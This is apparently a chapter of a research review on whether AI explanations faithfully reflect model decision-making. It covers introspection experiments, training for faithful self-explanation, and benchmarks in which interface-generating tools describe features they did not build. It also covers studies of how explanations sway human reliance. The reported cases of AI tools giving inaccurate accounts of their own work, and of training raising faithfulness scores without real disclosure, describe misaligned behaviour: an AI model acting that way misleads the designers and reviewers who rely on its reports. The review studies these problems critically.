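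Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This fits their finding that the models could not predict features of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write. It would be self-knowledge, but about what the model will do rather than why. Llama was no better than another model at predicting hidden influences on its own answers. It predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, while GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. A bracket assistant may likewise be no better than another model at predicting whether a senior engineer's preference will change its recommendation.

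In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Lindsey tested the third claim by changing a model's internal activity. Lindsey recorded the activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it while the model processed an unrelated prompt. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said it did and, in the capital-letters example, named something related to loudness or shouting. With the injection at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported and identified the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may have invented other details in their answers.

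Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to explaining a past decision. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's account of its earlier output therefore depended on internal states from before that output, a kind of access that Sarkar's argument leaves out. But recognising an unintended word requires much less than reporting how the model weighed mass against stiffness.

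Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models in the first experiment detected. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept. Four models with public weights often mistook these trials for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models may have noticed that something was unusual without recognising a change to their internal states. The test does not cover the bread experiment, and Singh and colleagues could not run it on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

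For design work, the difference between stored and current self-knowledge matters most when the context changes the weights a model gives to design criteria. An assistant could have learned in training that it usually favours low mass, and still report this after a brief about vibration has led it to favour stiffness. A tester could fit these weights under several briefs and check whether the assistant's reports change when the weights do.

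### Training on better explanations

Since training improved the weight reports, it might improve ordinary explanations too. The difficulty is that nobody can write down the correct explanation in advance, because it depends on the model. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed approximate ones. They blanked out each word of an input in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's answer:

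I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Here x is the input, ŷ the model's answer and w the word. The word with the largest effect counted as the "correct" explanation. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate".

Doi and colleagues trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, comparing pairs of sentences and sorting news by topic. They used three styles of explanation and counted an explanation as faithful if editing the input accordingly changed the model's answer. The larger model's results on tweets were:

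| What the explanation does | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Names the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Repeats the text with that word blanked out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Changes one word so that the answer should flip | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style, and fell in the other three. Training in one style also tended to improve scores in the others. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. After the larger model learned to name important words in tweets, its score rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news, but training in the other two styles transferred poorly.

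These percentages are low partly because the test is hard to pass. For the larger model, the constructed explanations of the first kind passed only about 30% of the time, because a tweet with several angry words stays negative when one is deleted. Similarly, deleting the mass figures might not change a recommendation that print time also supports, even if mass was the most important factor.

When Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning insertions that influenced them, the models also improved on two sets of questions they had not seen in training, with correlations of up to 0.69 between influence and mention. Transfer between kinds of insertion was weak only for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.18 on users' opinions after training on inserted words. Some of the figures need confirmation, because the paper gives the same two scores on users' opinions, 0.664 and 0.607, for models trained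 to predict an influence and for models trained to mention it.

Most designers can't retrain an assistant, but they can change the prompt. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt and the number of worked examples they gave GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models, then scored the resulting explanations by causal concept faithfulness. One set of questions asked the models to choose between two people in scenarios likely to elicit stereotypes, and the other came from medical licensing exams.

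On the stereotype questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 without worked examples, 0.49 with ten, and 0.42 when it explained its answer afterwards. Worked examples slightly raised its score on the medical questions, from 0.17 to 0.21. McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompting strongly affects faithfulness, but they used only 20 questions from each set. The 90% confidence interval is 0.32 to 0.91 for the score of 0.61 and 0.12 to 0.71 for the score of 0.42. These results are too uncertain to justify recommending any of the prompts to a designer.

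They also found that models with additional training to follow instructions scored higher on the medical questions. Llama 3 8B scored 0.29 with this training and 0.02 without it. They caution that such models may simply give clearer, more consistent responses, which are easier to score.

### Better explanations or better scores

Training that raises a faithfulness score may also change the model's decisions, which can raise the score even if the explanations stay the same. Doi and colleagues count how often an edit flips the answer, so a model that becomes less sure of its answers could score higher. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but after training in one of the three styles, the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. A tester could check for this by also removing random words. If that flips more answers after training than before, the model has become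 easier to sway, and part of the gain did not come from its explanations.

Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. They used the original model's decisions to label which insertions mattered, and did not update the labels as training changed the model. If the model's decisions drifted towards the labels, the score could rise without better disclosure. The researchers checked for one obvious trick, copying large parts of the question, and found no increase in copying. But the trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they judged that the insertion hadn't mattered, so a designer might lose useful context about the bracket while the score improves.

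The most convincing evidence would be improvement on a measure that training did not target. Doi's three styles look different, but the researchers scored all of them by editing the input and checking whether the answer changed. Success across styles could therefore reflect adaptation to that kind of test. Because measures of faithfulness often disagree, a gain on one gives little reason to expect a gain on another.

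For the bracket assistant, a tester could train it to report its weights for some kinds of part and then test it on others. The tester would compare the reported exchange rates with the fitted ones and confirm that the assistant still recommends the same parts as it did before the training. The tester should also ask an open question about what else affected the choice, because a form with spaces for mass, print time and stiffness has no place for b₀, the 0.6 that the assistant adds for whichever bracket comes first.

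## Does the explanation match the design and expert reasons?

Estimating how an assistant weighs trade-offs takes hundreds of recorded choices, and editing its reasoning trace requires access that few designers have. Comparing an explanation with the design it came with is much simpler, and tests whether the explanation describes the design accurately. A team can also check whether experts would have given the same reasons, which tests whether the reasons are good. Neither comparison shows directly whether those reasons led the model to the design.

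### Claims that a reviewer can check

Imteyaz and colleagues use the term *Design Theater* for design reasoning that sounds professional but has little to do with what a tool built. To measure it, they gave 24 tasks to five tools that turn a written request into a working interface: ChatGPT, Claude, Bolt, Vercel v0 and Firebase Studio. The tools ran on models from 2025, including GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight tasks were mainly about structure (how to organise information), eight about styling and eight about function, such as a booking process. Each tool did each task once, producing 120 interfaces.

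The researchers collected everything the tools told the user about the designs they produced, whether before, during or alongside the code. From this text they extracted every claim specific enough to check, such as "I will use a three-column grid" but not "I will make the design user-friendly". Two raters compared each claim with the interface and classified it as fully, partially or not implemented. A claim also counted as not implemented if the tool solved the problem differently.

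The raters agreed fairly well. Their weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 overall and between 0.53 and 0.85 for individual tools. Almost all disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as full and partial. The raters settled disagreements by discussion or left them to a third person.

The *Thinking Fidelity Score* (TFS) gives half credit for partial implementation:

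TFS = (N_full + 0.5 × N_partial) / N_total

In an invented example, a tool makes ten checkable claims about a booking form. Six are correct. Three are only partly true, such as the claim that the form rejects invalid entries, because the form rejects a malformed email address but accepts a date in the past. The last claim is about a dark mode that doesn't exist. With half credit for each partly true claim, the score is (6 + 0.5 × 3) / 10 = 0.75.

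The real averages were:

| Tool | All tasks | Structure | Styling | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bolt | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Vercel v0 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Firebase Studio | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Average of the five | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Firebase Studio lowers the overall average considerably; the other four tools average 0.81. Some of the figures are also imprecise because each tool had only eight tasks of each type. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Vercel v0 on functional tasks runs from 0.36 to 0.77.

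Claude and Bolt both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude scored 0.85 on functional tasks and Bolt 0.73. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also come from the instructions and software each company puts around the model. Two products built on the same model may therefore not describe their work equally well.

### What a score of 0.75 means

Imteyaz and colleagues describe the average score of 0.75 in their abstract as roughly 25% of rationales not being implemented, and in their results section as about one in four that "did not fully appear". Both descriptions are exact only if no claim was partially implemented. In the booking form example, which also scores 0.75, 10% of the claims are absent from the interface and another 30% are incomplete, so 40% do not fully appear.

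If n is the share of claims that are absent and p the share that are partially implemented, then

1 − TFS = n + p/2

With a score of 0.75, between 0 and 25% of the claims were absent (n), and between 25% and 50% were absent or incomplete (n + p). For the functional tasks, the abstract gives a failure rate of 34%, so by the same reasoning at most 34% of those claims were absent and at least 34% were absent or incomplete.

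A reviewer reading an explanation will quickly notice if a dark mode it claims is missing, but may test a form with one malformed email address, see the error message and conclude that the form checks its entries properly. If many of the lost points came from partial implementations, a reviewer who only looked quickly at each claimed feature would miss much of the problem.

The averages also give each interface the same weight, so an explanation with three checkable claims counts as much as one with thirty. Because the scores cover only the claims a tool makes, a tool can score well with a few safe ones, such as "The page has a header and a contact form", which are easy to fulfil but give the designer very little information.

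### Building what was described, but not what users needed

A second measure, the *Principle Adherence Score* (PAS), is based on what the tool should have built, whether or not its explanation mentioned it. For each task, Imteyaz and colleagues chose two usability principles from established frameworks, then wrote the request so that the users' situation called for both without naming them. The principles for functional tasks included keeping users informed about what the system is doing, letting them undo or leave an action, and preventing errors. Raters gave each principle 1 if the interface implemented it and 0 if it didn't, and the PAS is the average of the two ratings. Agreement between raters was higher than for the claims, with a kappa of 0.90.

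Each tool had 48 principles to implement, 16 for each type of task. Converted into counts, the scores are:

| Tool | Structure (of 16) | Styling (of 16) | Function (of 16) | Total (of 48) | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15 | 14 | 6 | 35 | 0.73 |
| Bolt | 14 | 14 | 1 | 29 | 0.60 |
| Vercel v0 | 13 | 13 | 1 | 27 | 0.56 |
| Claude | 13 | 12 | 1 | 26 | 0.54 |
| Firebase Studio | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 0.29 |

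Claude had the highest fidelity score, 0.87, but implemented only 26 of the 48 principles. On functional tasks, it scored 0.85 for fidelity and implemented one of 16 principles. A tool can score high on fidelity while implementing few principles because the score covers only what the tool mentions. The features that users needed were probably often missing from Claude's plans as well as its interfaces. A designer who checked every claim in such an explanation would find most of them true, but the booking form might still give users no way to correct a mistake.

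Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A form that catches some errors earns half credit for a claim about error checking, but raters had to score the matching principle as either 1 or 0. The researchers also required plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, without the component libraries that some of these tools normally use. They acknowledge that this may have lowered the PAS, because functional features take more work without libraries. They argue that it can't explain the fidelity scores, since each tool could choose what to claim. That seems mostly right, although a tool might still describe features that it would normally get from a library.

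The functional failures are also the hardest to see. An unsuitable colour is visible in a screenshot, but someone has to make an error in a form to discover that the form doesn't help users recover. Imteyaz and colleagues therefore worry most about reviewers without design training, although they studied only the interfaces, not how people read the explanations.

Much of this applies to the brackets too. If an assistant generates a bracket and describes it as 4 mm thick with a mass of 240 g, CAD software can check both figures without human raters. Checking a claim that the bracket deflects by less than 0.6 mm under its load takes a simulation or a physical test. A reader can't tell from a list of correct dimensions whether the assistant forgot to leave room for a screwdriver.

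### A gap without a cause

As Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge, a low fidelity score doesn't explain why the description and the interface differ. Suppose again that the explanation mentions a dark mode and the page has none. The tool may have planned one and dropped it while writing the code. It may have written the code, but a bug keeps the switch from appearing. Or it may have written the description afterwards, based on what such pages usually contain. The benchmark combines text from all stages of the process, so its score doesn't distinguish these cases.

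A designer can sometimes tell them apart. If the code contains styles for a dark mode but no switch, the tool probably tried to build it. The designer could also give the code alone to the same model in a new conversation and ask for a description. If the new description leaves out the dark mode, the original probably came from the plan rather than the code.

A perfect fidelity score wouldn't prove that an explanation is faithful. If a tool's explanation is "I used large type because many visitors are elderly," a rater can measure the type but can't tell from the interface why the tool chose it. The tool might use the same type size on every page it makes. To find out, a tester would have to change the visitors in the request from elderly people to students and check over several runs whether the type size changes.

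Imteyaz and colleagues' third measure, the *Design Homogeneity Index*, comes close to addressing this question. It compares the interfaces that different tools made for the same task, measuring the distance between them separately for overall appearance, colours and layout. Smaller distances mean more similar designs. The average distance between two tools varied little for appearance (0.119 to 0.151) and layout (0.181 to 0.211) but more for colours (20.6 to 39.7, on a different scale). The researchers are concerned that tools present familiar conventions as choices made for a particular audience.

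These distances provide only weak support for that concern. The study has no human designs for comparison, so it's unclear whether 0.151 is a small distance. Two tools might also produce similar booking pages because the task calls for a certain kind of page. A more direct test would compare one tool's pages for different audiences. If its page for elderly visitors looks just like its page for students, the audience is unlikely to be the reason for the large type.

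### Architecture decisions and the reasons people gave for them

A separate question is whether large type is a sensible choice for elderly visitors, and one way to answer it is to consider what experts would say. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 software architecture decisions, half from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and half from project discussions on the code-sharing platform GitHub. Each decision included a problem, the chosen solution and the reasons people gave for it. The researchers treated these people as experts and used their reasons as the standard.

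GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each received the problem and the solution and had to explain the decision. These models are old now, partly because the researchers wanted decisions newer than the models' training data, so that the models couldn't have memorised the reasons.

The researchers tried three methods. The first was a direct request for the rationale. The second asked the model to go through the advantages and disadvantages step by step. In the third, five agents divided the work, with one searching the web for background and another reviewing the analysis. *Precision* is the share of a model's arguments that matched an argument from the experts, and *recall* is the share of the experts' arguments that the model also gave. The researchers judged the remaining, extra arguments as helpful, uncertain or misleading. These are averages over the five models:

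| | Direct request | Step by step | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments per decision | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Precision | 0.278 | 0.237 | 0.267 |
| Recall | 0.627 | 0.684 | 0.715 |
| Extra arguments judged helpful | 89% | 91% | 92% |
| Extra arguments judged uncertain | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Extra arguments judged misleading | 4% | 3% | 2% |

The last three rows use the counts in the paper. Zhou and colleagues give lower percentages, such as 64% to 69% for helpful arguments, because they divide by all arguments, including those that matched the experts'. Their abstract gives 0.267 as the lowest precision, but their results include a lower value, 0.237, for the step-by-step method.

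The precision looks poor mainly because the models gave more arguments than the experts. For the 100 decisions, the experts gave about 198 arguments, while the models gave about 455 in response to the direct request. At that length, even a model that found every expert argument would have a precision of only 198/455, or 0.44. Recall, which is more informative here, shows that the models left out between 29% and 37% of the experts' arguments.

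Only a small percentage of the arguments were misleading, but an architect who reads ten explanations should expect to find about one. The models produced about 14 misleading arguments per 100 explanations with the direct request, and the five agents produced about 8. One misleading argument from GPT-3.5 Turbo was that running software components in separate processes would use resources more efficiently, which ignores the overhead of passing data between the processes. The step-by-step method brought out this problem because its instructions specifically called for disadvantages. Only 16% of the explanations produced without that instruction discussed any weakness of the decision.

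The models also lacked information about the projects. In one discussion about choosing the operating system Debian for a team's software containers, the people involved considered how much time they would lose adapting code written for other systems. The models' explanations typically left out this kind of practical experience. In the bracket example, a comparable reason might be that the workshop already has screws that fit bracket A.

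Zhou and colleagues called an argument "helpful" if it was correct and supported the decision, even if it was not one of the most important reasons for it. The first author rated all the explanations, and three colleagues reviewed the ratings. In an earlier trial on 15 explanations, two of them agreed well on these categories (a kappa of 0.74). But they were judging other people's projects, and an argument such as "this makes the system easier to test" can be correct for many decisions even if it was not the reason for any of them.

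Since the models were given the decision and only had to justify it, high recall shows that they can reconstruct experts' reasons for a given choice, but not that they would make the same choice or make it for those reasons. It would be useful to also present a rejected alternative as the team's decision and ask the models for its rationale. If that explanation is just as convincing, the explanation for the chosen solution is little evidence that the choice was right.

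### Choosing an interface and explaining the winner

The WiserUI-Bench benchmark lets researchers compare a model's choices between interface designs with its ability to explain the better option. For *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues collected 300 pairs of real interface designs that companies had compared in A/B tests. In these tests, a company shows different versions to different users and records which version leads more of them to do what it wants, such as signing up. Experts also explained why they thought the winning version worked better.

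In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark to test a system that predicts how people will respond to an interface. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and compared it with larger ones. In one task, the models saw both designs and predicted which would win, once with the winner shown first and once with it shown second. In another, the researchers told the models which design had won and asked why. The last column of the table gives the share of the experts' reasons that each model recovered.

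| Model | Correct, winner first | Correct, winner second | Correct in both orders | Expert reasons recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16.6% | 97.8% | 15.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 89.8% | 31.1% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 84.6% | 26.4% | 52.1% |
| InternVL-2.5-38B | 55.7% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 45.3% |
| PerceptUI | 62.1% | 86.4% | 44.3% | 69.1% |

Random guessing would be correct in both orders 25% of the time. These figures imply that o1 changed its choice when the order changed in about 83% of the pairs, nearly always choosing the design shown second. GPT-5 changed its choice in about 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 60%. This preference for the second design is too strong to be chance. Position mattered far more here than in the exam questions that Young reordered, probably because neither design is obviously better.

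When told the winner, o1 recovered more of the experts' reasons than any other model in the table except PerceptUI, although its own choices depended most on the order. InternVL was much less sensitive to order but recovered fewer reasons. A model can therefore be good at giving expert reasons for a design without using them consistently when it chooses. However, the models were explaining the winner they were given, not their own choices, so asking each model to explain its own choice in both orders would be a better test.

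Recall also rewards long lists, as in the architecture study, because adding a reason can't lower it. Bougie and colleagues also report an even more lenient version, the share of pairs for which a model recovered at least one expert reason. It was 84% for PerceptUI and 69% for GPT-5.

Another reason for caution about PerceptUI's choices is that its three accuracy figures are inconsistent. A model that is correct on 62.1% of the pairs in one order and 86.4% in the other must be correct in both orders on at least 62.1 + 86.4 − 100 = 48.5% of them. The paper reports 44.3%, so either one of the numbers is wrong or they come from different calculations. The other models' figures don't have this problem.

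The experts' reasons are also unproven. An A/B test shows which version did better, but the two versions may differ in wording, colour and layout. An expert who credits the larger button is interpreting the result. To confirm that interpretation, the company would have to run another test in which only the button's size differs.

### How far designers agree on a critique

Ordinary design reviews don't measure which design performs better, so a model's comments have to be compared with designers' opinions. *UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of such opinions, with 3,059 critiques of 983 mobile app screens by seven designers. One designer had 16 years of professional experience, and the others had between one and two. A single designer reviewed each screen and had to describe what good design would look like, how the screen fell short and how to fix it.

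The designers also judged 5,927 comments on the same screens by Gemini Pro Vision, an early model that accepts images. They considered only 776 (13.1%) valid, a figure now mainly of historical interest. But 256 of the valid comments made points that the designer hadn't raised. The designers' lists were therefore incomplete by their own judgement, so a model's comment can be valid even if it is missing from an expert's list.

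Bougie and colleagues later used these screens to compare newer models with human designers. In Duan's scoring system, a valid comment earns 1 point, a partially valid one 0.5 and an invalid one 0. The average was 0.35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.37 for GPT-5 without examples, 0.54 for PerceptUI and 0.75 for the designers. There were only 16 comments from PerceptUI and 17 from the designers, so a few different judgements would change the scores noticeably. Judgements did vary in the original study, where agreement among three raters was only fair (kappas of 0.30 and 0.31).

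The designers themselves scored 0.75, which suggests that reviewers considered a good part of what other designers had written to be invalid or only partly valid. If experts disagree this much about what is wrong with a screen, whether an explanation matches one expert's list is only weak evidence of its quality.

The critiques also rarely cover the areas where the tools that generate interfaces were weakest. They are mostly about layout, contrast, readable text, buttons and whether users can understand the screen. Only two of the 3,059 deal with keeping users informed about what the system is doing, and Duan and colleagues found that error prevention is missing from the main topics. This is because the designers were looking at single screenshots. PerceptUI also works from screenshots, and its developers note that it can't capture problems that appear only over several steps. A model's critiques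 could therefore match these experts' perfectly and still miss that a booking form loses the user's data after an error.

### Good reasons that the model didn't use

Models learn to write design reasons from text by people who know about design, so their reasons should resemble those of experts. Training can strengthen the resemblance. To train PerceptUI, Bougie and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5.5, the answer that a participant had chosen and asked it to explain why this answer fitted better than the alternatives. PerceptUI then learned to write such an explanation before its answer. It recovered 69.1% of the experts' reasons for winning designs with this training and 47.9% without it.

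PerceptUI was trained on examples that justify answers already given, although its explanations read like reasoning that leads to an answer. Training on these examples also improved its choices, so the explanations may well contribute to the answers. Tests that edit the explanation before the model answers could show whether they do. Bougie and colleagues warn against treating the explanations as the real causes of a participant's response. The same caution applies to the model's own choice, because the training rewarded explanations that fitted a known answer.

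In another experiment, annotators rated 120 explanations from each system, all about screens in cars, for overall usefulness on a five-point scale. PerceptUI averaged 3.94, compared with 3.56 for GPT-5 and 3.29 for Claude Opus 4.6. These ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show what influenced each model.

The bracket assistant's explanations could pass both checks even though it prefers whichever option comes first. Suppose it recommends A "because A is lighter" when A comes first and B "because B is stiffer" when B comes first. Both explanations match the parts, and an experienced engineer would accept either one. An engineer who sees both for the same pair of brackets would notice the conflict, and would next need to decide how much stiffness the job requires.

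## How explanations affect acceptance of right and wrong answers

A designer usually sees a pair of brackets in only one order, so they wouldn't notice that the assistant's explanations conflict. To measure how a single explanation affects decisions, researchers compare people who read an explanation with people who see only the model's answer. Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a known answer.

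### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of acceptance is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Researchers count it separately for the model's right and wrong answers, because more agreement is an improvement only when the model is right. Agreement alone doesn't show that the model influenced anyone, since a person may have reached the same answer without it.

Some studies therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the model's advice and let them change their minds. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) analyses such decisions with two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the model agree from the start. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people who start out wrong switch to the model's right answer. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often people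 who start out right keep their answer when the model's is wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) defines *false trust* as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct.

Suppose designers choose between two brackets at a time, and only one in each pair meets the brief's strict deflection limit. They make 200 choices seeing only the assistant's recommendation and another 200 seeing an explanation too. Half of the recommendations are right. The designers' own first choices are right 60% of the time, and they never change a choice that the assistant agrees with. All the numbers are invented.

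| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 100 | 76 | 84 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 100 | 52 | 60 |
| Switches to right advice, of 40 wrong first choices (RAIR) | 16 (0.40) | 24 (0.60) |
| Right first choices kept against wrong advice, of 60 (RSR) | 48 (0.80) | 40 (0.67) |
| False trust | 52/128 = 41% | 60/144 = 42% |
| Right final choices, of 200 | 124 | 124 |

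With the explanation, designers accept eight more right recommendations and eight more wrong ones, so they end up with the same number of good brackets. The explanation would look successful if a study reported only RAIR and harmful if it reported only RSR.

The result also depends on how often the assistant is right. If 90% of its recommendations were right and designers accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as in the table, the explanation would raise the share of right final choices from 73% to 80%. False trust would be about 7% both with and without the explanation. An explanation that makes designers more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, can therefore help them if the assistant is reliable. False trust is also comparable between studies only if the models were right equally often.

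### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without links to three sources. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend. Participants didn't know how often Theta was right and received no feedback.

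| Participants who agreed with Theta | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When participants saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible.

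Across right and wrong answers combined, participants were correct 44.5% of the time with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources alone. The explanations led people to accept more wrong answers but did not make them less accurate overall.

When there were no sources, participants also rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2% when Theta was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong. In the bracket example, a designer who is satisfied with "because A is lighter" may likewise not ask about stiffness.

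Theta's explanations contained facts that most participants didn't know, whereas participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) already had the relevant facts. Each of the 320 participants read 20 short tables about students or adults and predicted whether the student would pass a class or the adult earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

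Participants who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive, with exaggerated and manipulative language, increased reliance less than neutral ones did. A neutral tone therefore doesn't protect designers from overreliance.

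Being able to question the system may not help either. He and colleagues gave 306 people ten loan applications to judge, with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw no explanations, and another could open a dashboard of charts. Three more groups got explanations through a chat, which ran on GPT-4 for one group. The chat improved people's understanding of the system and increased their trust compared with the dashboard, though He and colleagues describe these gains as limited. People relied too much on the system with both the dashboard and the chat, and GPT-4 made this worse.

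He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Across all five groups, participants were right 64.5% of the time, less often than if they had always accepted the advice. The GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off in Schemmer's ratios. RAIR was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based only on features of the case, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both effect sizes are uncertain, with confidence intervals of 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain and 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss.

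*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports more favourable results. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. However, the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because explanations did not have a measurably different effect on whether people followed right or wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, explanations can raise appropriate reliance by making people agree more often in general, as in the bracket example with a 90% reliable assistant.

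### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation, whereas Kim and colleagues tested only one. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants were meant to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

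The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and explanations.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
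|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. One-sided explanations did increase acceptance of both kinds of answer. But traces increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points without increasing acceptance of wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should do. Summaries also increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, though less than two-sided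 explanations did. False trust was highest without any explanation, although Palod and colleagues claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased it.

The groups were also small, each judging about 100 wrong answers. A difference between two groups of less than about 14 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance, and that threshold is higher if each person's judgements tend to be similar. Two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 7 points compared with the answer alone, and the main text reports no significance tests. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger trial.

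The value of an explanation may also depend on what the reader knows. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, their accuracy was 46.7% with the bare answer, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one and 58.9% with the full trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, their accuracy was 80.0% with the bare answer but 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. The invented objections in the two-sided explanations may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgement, although this group probably included few cases.

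That problem could be smaller for design decisions. An exam answer is either right or wrong, so a two-sided explanation of a right answer has to include an argument for something false. In the bracket example, both halves of "A is lighter, but less stiff" are true, and the second half gives the drawback that "because A is lighter" leaves out.

### Well-written explanations of bad forecasts

People often judge an explanation by how well it reads. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the quality of a text from its effect on decisions. It used the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as readers, so the results can only suggest how people might behave.

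The decisions concerned a conventional machine-learning model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a short explanation based on the forecast and a list of how much each input had raised or lowered it. The same two models then judged the forecasts, sometimes with the explanation and sometimes with only the underlying figures. In an earlier study, an automatic grader had given explanations of this kind 4.0 to 4.8 points out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

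In one experiment, the judges estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with a placebo, an explanation of a different week's forecast. These differences are small enough to be chance. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text increased confidence regardless of its content. This conclusion is a little strong, since the placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

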